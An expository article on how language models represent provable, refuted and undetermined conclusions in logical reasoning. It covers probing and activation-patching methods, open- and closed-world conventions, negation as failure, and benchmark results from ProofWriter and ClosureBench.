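# How language models represent unprovable and undetermined conclusions in logical reasoning

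## Provable, refuted and undetermined conclusions, and how a model's layers are read

In a deductive reasoning task, the reasoner receives facts and rules and judges whether they prove a further statement, refute it, or leave it undetermined. Large language models usually answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A model may reach "this cannot be proved" in a different way from "this can be proved", at a different layer of its network, or less reliably. One successful derivation is enough to show that a statement is provable, but showing that it is unprovable requires ruling out every possible derivation.

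### A running example

Take these premises:

- Anna is kind, and Anna is tall.
- Kind people are helpful.
- Helpful people are trusted.
- Trusted people are busy.
- People who are helpful and patient are calm.
- Tall people are not short.

"Anna is busy" is provable in three steps, since kindness makes her helpful, helpfulness makes her trusted, and trust makes her busy. "Anna is short" is refuted, because the last rule directly yields its negation. "Anna is calm" is undetermined. Only one rule leads to calm, and it has two conditions. Anna meets the first, but the second is that she is patient, and the premises contain no information about that.

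Logicians make the distinction exact with entailment. A set of premises S entails a statement H, written S ⊨ H, if H is true in every possible situation where all of S is true. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines the three labels in terms of entailment, assuming that S does not contradict itself.

| Statement H | Relation to the premises | Label | Label of "not H" |
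|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is busy | S ⊨ H | provable ("true") | refuted |
| Anna is short | S ⊨ not-H | refuted ("false") | provable |
| Anna is calm | neither | undetermined ("unknown") | undetermined |

Two situations show that "calm" belongs in the bottom row. In one, Anna is kind, tall, helpful, trusted, busy, not short, patient and calm. In the other, she has the same first six traits but is neither patient nor calm. Every premise holds in both situations. The rule about calm people holds in the second because it applies only to patient people. The first situation shows that the premises do not entail "Anna is not calm", and the second shows that they do not entail "Anna is calm".

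Learning that Anna is patient would prove that she is calm. Learning that she is impatient would still leave the question open, since the rule gives one way of being calm and does not exclude others. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes a task in which a model receives an unprovable statement and has to name a missing fact that would make it provable.

Strictly, a provable statement is one that a reasoner can derive by applying the rules, while an entailed statement is one that holds in every situation fitting the premises. The two tests agree for the Anna premises, but they can differ. For example, "trusted people are busy" and "Bob is not busy" entail that Bob is not trusted, but a procedure that only runs rules from condition to conclusion never derives this.

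"Unprovable" covers both refuted and undetermined statements, and experiments differ in which of the two they contain. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) train small models on puzzles in which no rule has a negative conclusion. No statement in these puzzles can be refuted, so every unprovable query is undetermined, although the models choose between only two labels. In ProofWriter's data, an undetermined statement such as "Anna is calm" counts as "unknown" in an open world, where the premises may be incomplete, and as "false" in a closed world, where whatever cannot be derived is false.

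### Undetermined, not known, and declined

A model can answer "unknown", or something like it, for reasons unrelated to the premises. When asked whether Anna is calm, even an ideal reasoner answers "unknown", because the premises don't settle the question. They do settle whether Anna is busy, but a model may fail to complete the chain of inferences after "trusted" and give a false "unknown". Or suppose the premises included Anna's home address. A model asked for it might refuse, replying that it does not share personal details, even though the premises state the answer.

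A false "unknown" looks exactly like a correct one, unlike a refusal, which is usually recognisable from its wording. Huang and colleagues measured how common false "unknown" answers are on 204 items from FOLIO, a benchmark of short stories whose premises and conclusions also come as logical formulas. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a label, with no written reasoning, and told them not to use "unknown" for doubt about their own reasoning. GPT-5.2 still answered "unknown" on 41.5% of the items that the premises settle, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 72.6%. Huang and colleagues warn that the strict format probably understates what either model can do. Of GPT-5.2's 117 "unknown" answers, 56 were on questions with a definite answer, as were 98 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 154. A researcher who sorted internal activity by the model's answer alone would therefore mix correct "unknown" answers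 with mistaken ones.

The last column of the table provides a partial check on a model's answers. Negating a statement swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged. If a model answers "unknown" to "Anna is busy" and "false" to "Anna is not busy", the two answers cannot both be right, and the second suggests that the first is wrong. A model that answers "unknown" to both statements passes the check but may still be wrong.

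### What happens in a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into each vector, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each vector separately.

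Each part adds its result to the vector already there. If h(l) is the vector at some token after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the contribution of attention and m(l) that of the perceptron. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for this running sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have added to it. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. What a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a final step known as unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from those scores into probabilities for the next token.

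In most language models, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. When the premises of a logic puzzle come before the question, the activations over the premises therefore cannot depend on the question. When the model reaches "Is Anna calm?", it has either already worked out some consequences of the premises or must work them out while processing the question's tokens. Vompa and Tammet let tokens within the problem statement attend to later tokens in it as well. This gives their models an advantage that ordinary chat models lack, so layer numbers from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

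### Probes, the logit lens and interventions

To find out whether layer 12 of a model separates provable from undetermined queries, a researcher can run thousands of puzzles through the model, record the activation h at the last token after that layer, and fit a simple classifier to the recordings:

p = σ(w · h + b).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is near 1 for provable queries and near 0 for undetermined ones. This classifier is a linear probe. Its accuracy on new puzzles measures how easily one can read the distinction from that layer, and training a probe at each layer shows how accuracy changes from the bottom of the network to the top.

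A probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum can pick out the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the fact that researchers train the model and the probe separately and score the probe without reference to how the model produces its answers. He reports work with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes recovered a property even though the models were trained on data where it never varied and so could not help with the task. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that contributes to the output.

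A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. One check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. A small difference suggests memorisation. The method suits properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. Provability is even further from the single-word case because it depends on an entire set of premises.

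Surface cues are a more immediate worry. In one standard way of generating puzzles, Vompa and Tammet found a correlation of 0.43 between whether a query was provable and how often it occurred in the problem. A probe trained on such puzzles could beat chance by counting those occurrences. They reduced the correlation in the combined data to 0.08 by adding near-identical pairs of puzzles with opposite labels, but concede that subtler cues may remain.

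The logit lens requires no training. It skips the remaining layers and passes an intermediate layer's activation directly through the model's final normalisation and unembedding steps. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream. For "Is Anna calm?", one way to identify a commitment layer is to track the scores of "true", "false" and "unknown" across layers and find the layer from which the final answer's score stays highest.

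The lens only detects what a layer's activation already expresses in terms of output words. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite the leading word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a leading word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it gave poor predictions for several other models, including BLOOM. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, fits a small correction for each layer before the unembedding. The bias matters when comparing answers, because if the lens scores the word "unknown" too low in the middle layers, "unknown" will seem to arrive late even when the model has distinguished the undetermined cases early on.

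To find out what information a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it. The most common causal intervention is activation patching, which takes three runs. In the Anna puzzle, the first run could use a source prompt that begins "Anna is kind and patient", which makes "Anna is calm" provable. The second uses the original opening, "Anna is kind and tall", which leaves "Anna is calm" undetermined. The third repeats the original prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the first run. If the answer changes from "unknown" to "true", that activation was sufficient, in this prompt, to carry the relevant difference between the prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the information that mattered was elsewhere. Each swap tests one location in one pair of prompts, so researchers repeat the test across layers,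 tokens and many pairs before drawing a general conclusion.

Probes and interventions can disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influenced the answer, but probes could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same tokens accurately, but patching them had little effect, apparently because the token that produces the answer no longer used them. Counting objects in images is very different from deduction in text, but the result shows that the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the layer where the model makes its decision.

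### Direct answers and written reasoning

One pass through the network produces one token. If a model replies to "Is Anna busy?" with the single word "true", it has to do all the inference in one pass, through a fixed number of layers. When the model writes out a chain of thought ("Anna is kind, so she is helpful; she is helpful, so she is trusted"), each new token joins the input for the next pass. The model can then reason from "Anna is trusted" as though it were a given fact.

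A model with dozens of layers should have enough depth for three steps, but there are limits in principle. When every rule has a single condition, proving a statement amounts to finding a path through a network of links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem up to a bounded input length, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Rules that join several conditions, like the one about calm people, are harder. They are Horn clauses, and if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, even a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot correctly decide satisfiability for all sets of such clauses. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a model will fail on a puzzle the size of Anna's.

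In practice, extra layers help a good deal. When Vompa and Tammet increased their models from 8 layers to 128, direct answers did as well as written reasoning on puzzles needing up to six rounds of rule application, the most in the training data. Written reasoning still did better on deeper puzzles, of up to twelve rounds. The length of their written traces also depends on the answer. A trace stops as soon as the query appears, but if the query is unprovable, it continues until the rules yield nothing new. A trace for "Anna is calm" would therefore have to go through "helpful", "trusted" and "busy" before ending.

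Whether a model answers directly or writes out its reasoning first determines what a layer-by-layer measurement can reveal. In a direct answer, the judgement has to form between the first layer and the last, and researchers can use a probe or lens to look for where. After a written chain, the text may already contain the sentence "nothing shows that Anna is patient", and readings taken at the final word may show little more than the model copying a conclusion it reached many tokens earlier.

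## Closed worlds, open worlds and negation as failure

The premises include no information on whether Anna is patient, so the rules never yield "Anna is calm". Whether the correct answer is "unknown" or "false" depends on a convention about missing information. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in a timetable concludes there is none, because timetables list every train. Someone who hears a friend describe a party without mentioning Anna can't conclude that she stayed at home. The people who build a reasoning benchmark have to pick a convention.

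### Open, closed and locally closed worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two conventions for programs that answer questions by deduction from a database. Under the open-world assumption (OWA), the program gives only the answers that it can prove. Under the closed-world assumption (CWA), it also draws conclusions from the lack of a proof: if "Anna is calm" has no proof, the program takes "Anna is not calm" to be true. Reiter limits this step to positive ground atoms, which are statements that ascribe a property or relation to named individuals and contain no negation. If S ⊢ A means that A is derivable from the premises S, the closed-world premises are

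CWA(S) = S ∪ {not-A : A is a positive ground atom and S ⊬ A}.

The step must be limited to positive statements. Neither "Anna is calm" nor "Anna is not calm" can be proved from the original premises, so a program that also applied the step to negative statements would conclude that she is both calm and not calm.

Even with this limit, the closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose the premises include "Anna is patient or stubborn". If neither half can be derived, the assumption adds that she is not patient and that she is not stubborn, which together contradict the premise. This cannot happen with consistent sets of Horn clauses, in which no rule concludes "this or that". Most Anna-style logic puzzles consist of such sets.

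Many real records are complete in some respects only. A hospital's database may list every person with access to the pharmacy but only some of each patient's allergies. The local closed-world assumption (LCWA) covers such cases. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, define it as the closed-world rule restricted to predicates on a stated list of complete ones, a predicate being a property or relation such as "is calm". The answers about Anna then depend on the list:

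| Convention | "Anna is patient" | "Anna is calm" |
|---|---|---|
| OWA | unknown | unknown |
| CWA | false | false |
| LCWA, only "patient" complete | false | unknown |
| LCWA, only "calm" complete | unknown | false |

In the third row, Anna is definitely not patient, so the rule about calm people can't apply to her. She might still be calm for some other reason, and the list does not include "calm", so whether she is calm is undetermined.

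In the fourth row, if Anna is helpful but not calm, the rule about calm people implies that she can't be patient, since patience would have made her calm. A reasoner using full classical logic would therefore answer "false" to both questions. The "unknown" in that row is correct only for a procedure that, like Belardinelli and colleagues', first runs the rules forwards and then fills the gaps one predicate at a time.

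### Negation as failure

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) appeared in the same volume as the published version of Reiter's chapter. It adds one rule to a theorem prover that lets it infer "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed.

To evaluate "Anna is calm", the prover first looks for that statement among the facts and does not find it. It then tries the only rule that concludes that someone is calm, which requires Anna to be helpful and patient. It can prove "helpful" from "kind", but it finds no fact or rule that establishes "patient", so this branch fails. With no other rule to try, the prover infers "Anna is not calm".

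Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption agree here, but the closed-world assumption requires only that no proof exists, while Clark's rule also requires the search for one to end. If we add the rules "calm people are serene" and "serene people are calm", a prover that works backwards from "calm" has to check "serene", which sends it back to "calm", and it never finishes. No proof of "Anna is calm" exists, so she is not calm under the closed-world assumption, but a plain backward search with Clark's rule gives no answer. Applying the rules forwards from the facts avoids the loop in puzzles with a fixed set of names and properties, because eventually there are no new facts to derive.

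Clark justified the inference by showing that it is classical reasoning from a richer set of premises, which he called the completed database. Completion treats the given facts and rules as exhaustive definitions. For part of the running example it yields:

- A person is helpful if and only if they are kind.
- A person is calm if and only if they are helpful and patient.
- Nobody is patient.

The last line is there because no fact or rule would make someone patient. "Anna is not calm" follows from these lines by ordinary entailment, though not from the original premises. Completion also includes identity conditions, which ensure, for example, that Anna and Bob are different people. Clark proved that whatever his rule infers follows from the completed database. Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd (1983) proved the converse for Horn clause programs in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*. If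 the completed database of such a program entails the negation of a ground atom, the search for that atom fails in finitely many steps.

### How a new fact withdraws a conclusion

We can add the rule "people not known to be patient are restless" to the original premises. Under negation as failure, a person is "not known to be patient" if every attempt to prove that they are patient fails. Every attempt fails for Anna, so she is restless.

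Now someone reports that Anna is patient. Her patience can be proved, so the rule about restless people no longer applies to her. Nothing else supports "Anna is restless", so that conclusion must be withdrawn, even though every earlier premise still holds. Under the closed-world assumption, the same report changes "Anna is calm" from false to true.

Classical entailment never behaves like this. It is monotonic, which means that for any further fact F,

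if S ⊨ H, then S ∪ {F} ⊨ H.

This follows from the definition of entailment, because every situation that fits both S and F also fits S, so H holds there too. Negation as failure is non-monotonic because its conclusions depend partly on what the premises lack. In Clark's completion, the report about Anna replaces "nobody is patient" with "a person is patient if and only if they are Anna", so the new completed premises no longer include all the old ones.

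Under the open-world assumption, adding a fact can also change "unknown" to a definite answer, but nobody has to retract a conclusion about Anna. "Unknown" describes how the statement relates to the premises, and the new fact changes that relation.

Under negation as failure, proving one statement can also require showing that another has no proof. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes a puzzle from an earlier closed-world dataset. The puzzle has only two facts: a circuit includes a battery, and its wire is metal. Under the rules, a circuit is powered if it has a battery that is not flat, and complete if it has no switch. Metal wires conduct, and current runs through a circuit that is powered, complete and conducting. The current therefore runs, but two of the three branches of the proof depend on failed searches, since nothing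 shows that the battery is flat or that the circuit has a switch. If "the battery is flat" were added as a fact, the conclusion would no longer follow. In a dataset of this kind, some statements that count as true require the same exhaustive checking as statements with no proof.

### ProofWriter's two versions

Tafjord and colleagues built both conventions into ProofWriter's data. They generated small logic programs and turned them into English with templates. For each convention, they produced five datasets of 100,000 questions, which need up to five steps of inference. The closed-world version uses negation as failure and has two labels, true and false. Its puzzles contain no negative facts and no rules with negative conclusions, because the convention already treats everything unproved as false. The open-world version adds explicit negation, such as "the lion is not young", and a third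 label, unknown.

Questions in both versions can be positive or negated. To answer one, Tafjord and colleagues' iterative model generates every consequence of the premises, then looks for the question among them, and then for its negation. What happens when it finds neither depends on the version:

| Consequences include | Version | "Anna is calm" | "Anna is not calm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna is calm" | either | true | false |
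| "Anna is not calm" | open | false | true |
| neither | closed | false | true |
| neither | open | unknown | unknown |

In the closed-world version, "true" is the correct answer both to a positive question that has a proof and to a negated question whose positive form has none. If someone trains a probe to separate "true" from "false" on this data without sorting the questions by polarity, both classes will contain successful and failed derivations.

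In the closed version, Tafjord and colleagues record each statement that a proof assumes to be false as a single starting point, alongside the given facts. The proof leaves out the failed search for a way to prove that statement, so its number of steps can understate the work needed to establish the conclusion.

Comparing a model's behaviour on the two versions does not isolate the effect of the convention, because the premises differ too. Only the open version has negative facts and conclusions, and a model might perform better or worse on those for reasons unrelated to missing information.

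### Unknown to which proof system?

The open-world labels also have a weakness, because a statement can be labelled "unknown" even when it or its negation is entailed. Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true if the puzzle states it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. This definition only allows reasoning from a rule's conditions to its conclusion, so it omits proof by contradiction and modus tollens, the step that showed Bob was not trusted in the earlier example.

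Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, found six such items while testing a different idea. They had GPT-4 translate each puzzle into code for Z3, an automated theorem prover. GPT-4 also wrote concrete examples for each premise, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it, and the system accepted a translation only if Z3 confirmed all of them. On 600 of ProofWriter's open-world items, 75.2% of translations (about 451) passed. The verified answers disagreed with the dataset on six items, all labelled "unknown", although two of the statements were provably true and four were provably false.

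One of the six asks whether Gary is nice. Three of its premises settle the matter:

- Gary is not white.
- Kind things are white.
- Nice things are kind.

The puzzle contains no other fact about Gary, and no rule in it has "not white" as a condition. Running the rules forwards therefore yields nothing new about him, so the label is "unknown". But if Gary were nice, he would be kind and therefore white, which contradicts the first premise. So Gary is not nice, and the correct classical answer is "false".

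The gap can also affect positive conclusions. In a second item, Charlie is round and cold, and anything round and not nice is not cold. If Charlie were not nice, he would not be cold, so he must be nice. Under another rule, nice things are kind, so "Charlie is kind" is provable, but it is also labelled "unknown".

Raza and Milic-Frayling treat these labels as mistakes and give corrections, but the labels follow from the semantics that Tafjord and colleagues chose. The disagreement is about which kinds of proof count, and a question that only asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown given the information above does not specify which. Raza and Milic-Frayling have the better case when the test is in plain English, because most readers would accept the argument about Gary, and a model that found it would be marked wrong even though its reasoning was correct.

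The six items are about 1.3% of the 451, but they aren't spread evenly across the labels. Forward chaining derives only what the premises entail, so any conclusion it misses is labelled "unknown". If the 600 items kept the dataset's even split between three labels, about 200 had that label, and at least 3% of those were wrong by classical standards. The real number may be higher, since roughly 149 items never passed verification. The errors are therefore concentrated in the class that matters for research on undetermined statements. The opposite error also occurs in FOLIO, where Raza and Milic-Frayling found an undetermined item labelled "false". They suspect that one premise was mistranslated into logic.

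### ClosureBench

Belardinelli and colleagues built ClosureBench from 320 scenarios in eight practical settings, including cloud software, hospital access and library services. Each scenario appears three times, for a total of 960 questions. The facts, rules and query stay the same across the three versions, and only the assumption changes, which is open-world, closed-world or local closed-world.

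The prompt states the convention and lists the complete predicates, so the model does not have to infer which records are complete. It also specifies the proof system, in which a rule yields its conclusion only when all its conditions are true, and the convention applies only after the rules yield no further conclusions. These instructions remove most of the ambiguity that affects the ProofWriter items.

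A program assigns the correct answers. Let F⁺ be the positive facts, F⁻ the explicit negative facts and R the rules, and let Cl(F⁺) be everything obtained by applying R to F⁺ until nothing new appears. For a query q = P(e), which asks whether entity e has property P, the program takes these steps in order:

1. If q is in Cl(F⁺), the answer is true.
2. Otherwise, if q is in F⁻, the answer is false.
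3. Otherwise, q is missing. The answer is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. Under the local assumption, it is false if P is on the list of complete predicates and unknown if it is not.

In one scenario, the only fact is that Service F passed its unit tests. The only rule lets a service deploy if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Nothing in the record concerns approval, so "Service F may deploy" cannot be derived. The correct answer is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. In the local version, the list of complete predicates includes both approval and permission to deploy, so the answer is also "false".

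In 128 of the scenarios, which serve as controls, the facts and rules either prove the query or explicitly deny it, so the correct answer is the same in all three versions. In the other 192, which Belardinelli and colleagues call the core scenarios, the facts and rules do neither, so the answer depends on the convention. Their main measure, core switch accuracy, is the share of core scenarios on which a model gets all three versions right.

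They tested six models three times each at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output. The last two columns below cover the core scenarios under the local assumption. The first of these is for cases where the queried predicate is complete and the answer is "false", and the second is for cases where it is open and the answer is "unknown". All figures are percentages averaged over the three runs.

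| Model | All questions | Core switch | Local, complete | Local, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Overall accuracy ranges from 71.18% to 99.86%, and core switch accuracy from 18.23% to 99.31%. The two measures differ because a system can ignore the convention and still do well on the controls. Belardinelli and colleagues calculate that a fixed baseline, which reads every missing fact the same way whatever the prompt, scores 70% overall and 0% on core switch accuracy.

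They also report a second baseline with 90% overall accuracy and 0% core switch accuracy, but these figures are incompatible because failing every core scenario means at least 192 errors, which caps overall accuracy at 80%. A policy that follows the open-world and closed-world instructions correctly and treats every local case as open would reach exactly 90% overall and get half of the core scenarios right. DeepSeek V4 Flash's core switch accuracy of 68.8% looks less impressive against that 50% baseline than against 0%.

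The most common error of the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium is close to that policy. All three were right every time the local answer was "unknown", but they often also answered "unknown" when the queried predicate was on the complete list and the answer was "false". Nearly all of Mistral Medium's errors were of this kind, with about 41 of roughly 42 per run on local questions about a complete predicate. It could evidently apply the rules, recognise that a query was missing and answer "false" when every predicate was complete, but it did not reliably check whether the queried predicate was on the list.

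Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small made errors in both directions. Scout answered "false" on only 4.5% of the questions where local closure required it, but was wrong on almost half of those where the predicate was open. Its answers under the local assumption had little to do with the list. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, nearly solved the benchmark and outscored DeepSeek and Mistral models from 2026. Its score makes it unlikely that unclear questions or bad labels explain the other models' errors, but Belardinelli and colleagues do not establish why it did so much better.

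Raising the temperature to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random, barely changed overall accuracy for four of the models. Core switch accuracy changed much more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it fell from 77.4% to 61.1%, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where it fell from 68.8% to 59.2%. Those two models' handling of missing facts seems less stable than their overall accuracy.

#### From answers to actions

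Three extensions test whether the same errors affect what an AI agent does. In Ask/Act, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record was complete and the model should have denied the request, the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%.

SourceScope divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and another that is only partial. The model has to give an answer, name the source that supports it and classify the missing information as open or closed. Mistral Medium gave the right answer 91.6% of the time but got all three parts right only 79.3% of the time, so some of its correct answers came with the wrong source or classification. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly made the opposite error from the one it made in the main test. It treated information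 missing from a partial source as closed in 29.7% of the relevant cases, and failed to treat a complete source as closed in only 4.7%.

ClosureShift changes the convention in the middle of a conversation. In the first turn every predicate is open, and the answer is "unknown". In the second every predicate is complete, and the answer becomes "false". The third turn keeps the facts the same but shortens the list of complete predicates. In half of the 100 conversations, the shorter list still includes the queried predicate, so the answer should remain "false". Models almost always changed their answer correctly when a change was required. Where the answer should have stayed the same, Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in 33% of conversations, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. The shorter list seems to have made these models treat the whole record as open.

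All these results come from questions written with templates. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test more natural wording, let the agents use tools, or include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results show that a model can follow rules accurately and still misread what a missing fact means, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Derivation and the output word

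A model can answer "unknown" for Service F in two stages. It first fails to derive permission to deploy, then converts that failure into an answer according to the convention. The first stage should have the same result in all three versions of a scenario, and only the second should differ. Mistral Medium's errors suggest that the second stage can fail when the first succeeds, although this evidence comes only from the model's answers.

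Most three-way datasets use the open-world assumption throughout, so every undetermined query has "unknown" as its correct answer. If a probe separates these queries from provable ones at layer 20, it may be detecting either the result of the derivation or the model's preparation to output a particular word. The logit lens is even more closely tied to the output word, since it works by scoring output words.

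Changing the convention while keeping the premises fixed would help to tell these apart. Belardinelli and colleagues recorded only answers, and none of the experiments described so far examined a model's layers while the convention changed. A researcher could train a probe on open-world questions to separate derived from underived queries, then test it on the closed-world versions, where the answer to the underived queries is "false". If the probe's accuracy fell sharply, it had probably been detecting the word "unknown".

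The position of the instructions matters for such a test. ClosureBench's prompts state the convention before the facts and the query, so it can affect the activations at every later token. If the convention came at the end, a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones would have identical activations over the facts, rules and query in all three versions, and any difference could arise only once the model reached the convention.

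ClosureBench's questions are all positive, so "true" is the correct answer only when the query is derivable, whatever the convention. A probe that appears to detect successful derivations could still be detecting only that the model is about to answer "true". The negated questions in ProofWriter's closed-world data can distinguish these possibilities. "Anna is not calm" is true there because the search for a proof of "Anna is calm" fails, so a probe for successful derivations should group it with the underived queries even though its answer is "true".

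## What it takes to establish that no proof exists

The case for expecting "this cannot be proved" to be harder than "this can be proved" has four steps:

1. A single derivation shows that a conclusion is provable.
2. A conclusion is unprovable only if every possible derivation fails.
3. Ruling out every derivation takes more work than finding one.
4. More work requires more layers, or leaves more room for error.

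Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition. Step 3 depends on the logic, because in some logics one small piece of evidence, which complexity theorists call a certificate, rules out all derivations. A certificate is quick to check, even if it may be slow to find. Step 4 depends on how the work is arranged, since a transformer can run many checks in the same layer if none of them needs another's result.

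### One set that rules out every derivation

A list of three rule applications certifies that "Anna is busy" is provable. For Horn rules, an equally simple certificate shows that "Anna is calm" is unprovable. It is a set of statements that contains all the facts but not "calm", and that contains the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all in the set. Here the set is kind, tall, helpful, trusted, busy and not short, with "not short" treated as one more property. Every derivation starts from the facts, and applying a rule to statements in the set only produces other statements in the set, so no derivation of any length reaches "calm".

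This set is also the complete set of derivable facts, the smallest one that fits the premises. Garg explains in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* that if two situations satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does the situation in which only their shared truths hold. This is why a smallest set exists. "Anna is patient or stubborn" lacks this property. It is true if she is only patient or only stubborn, but in the situation that keeps only what those two share, she is neither, so the statement is false.

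Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, build the set in rounds. If F₀ is the set of given facts, then

Fᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ ∪ {the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in Fᵢ},

and the process stops when a round adds nothing. The simplest program rechecks every rule in every round. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, credits Dowling and Gallier with a 1984 proof that a better program needs only linear time, meaning time proportional to the length of the premises. One way to achieve this is to keep a count of unmet conditions for each rule. Each new fact lowers the counts of the rules that mention it, and a rule fires when its count reaches zero.

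The same procedure therefore proves "busy" and establishes that "calm" has no proof, within the same time limit. It can stop early if the query is provable, but this saves no time when the query is the last fact to appear.

Sometimes a much smaller certificate is enough, such as the pair "calm" and "patient". Neither is a given fact, no rule concludes "patient", and the only rule for "calm" requires "patient". So "patient" cannot be derived, and therefore neither can "calm". We can check this without knowing whether Anna is trusted or busy.

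Step 3 therefore fails for Horn rules. When the premises include explicit negation, a statement is undetermined only if neither it nor its negation can be derived, but both can be checked against one complete set of derivable facts. Showing that a statement is refuted is even easier, since it takes only one derivation of its negation.

Errors in step 4 also matter less than they seem to, because Horn reasoning is monotonic. A reasoner that overlooks some rule applications can only lose conclusions, so it may call a provable query unprovable but never the reverse. In a task with two labels, a program that applied no rules would get every unprovable query right, except any it mistook for given facts. To get "calm" wrong, a reasoner has to make a false inference, for example by applying the rule about calm people without checking that Anna is patient.

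### Where the asymmetry reverses, and where it is real

Full propositional logic allows premises such as "Anna is patient or stubborn". Suppose we add that premise and ask whether it follows that Anna is patient. We can show that it doesn't by finding one situation in which every premise holds and Anna is stubborn but not patient. Such a situation is called a countermodel, and checking it takes one pass through the premises. Showing that a conclusion does follow means covering every situation, and n yes-or-no statements allow 2ⁿ of them. A proof is often far shorter than a list of all these situations, but nobody has found a proof system that gives short proofs of all entailed conclusions, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

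Here the short certificate shows that a conclusion is unprovable. Showing that a statement is undetermined takes two situations, as it did for "calm", but these are still quick to check. Finding them can be hard, however, so the reversal applies to the length of the evidence and does not guarantee a quick search.

First-order logic adds statements about all objects, of which there may be infinitely many. A program can list every possible proof in order of length, and if the conclusion follows, the program will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end. In some of these cases a small countermodel shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can establish this in every case.

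The same problem arises with Horn rules once they can refer to new objects. Dantsin and colleagues give a two-line program that amounts to "Anna is kind" and "the mother of a kind person is kind". Each round adds another generation, so forward chaining never finishes. They also show that rules of this type can express addition and multiplication, and therefore equations that no general procedure can solve.

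Puzzles with a fixed list of names avoid this difficulty. Krötzsch notes that a rule about m people in a puzzle with N names has Nᵐ specific instances. With ten names, a rule about three people therefore has 1,000 instances. These instances add a finite amount of work, which affects both labels.

| Premises | Certificate that H is provable | Certificate that H is unprovable | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
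| Horn rules, fixed names | a derivation | a closed set of statements without H | linear in the number of rule instances, for both labels |
| Full propositional logic | a proof, possibly very long | one countermodel | exists, but no known method is always fast |
| Full first-order logic | a finite proof | none in general | confirms provable conclusions only |

Step 3 holds without qualification only in the last row. For Horn puzzles like Anna's, any difference between the labels must come from the order of the steps.

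### Three measures of depth

A transformer can do many computations in parallel but has a limited number of layers, so the total amount of work matters less than the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. For a provable query, the length of this chain is its proof depth, the round in which forward chaining first derives it. "Busy" has a proof depth of 3. Proof depth can be smaller than the number of rule applications, because several rules may fire in the same round. Vompa and Tammet point out that proof depth is the same whether counted forwards from the facts or backwards from the query.

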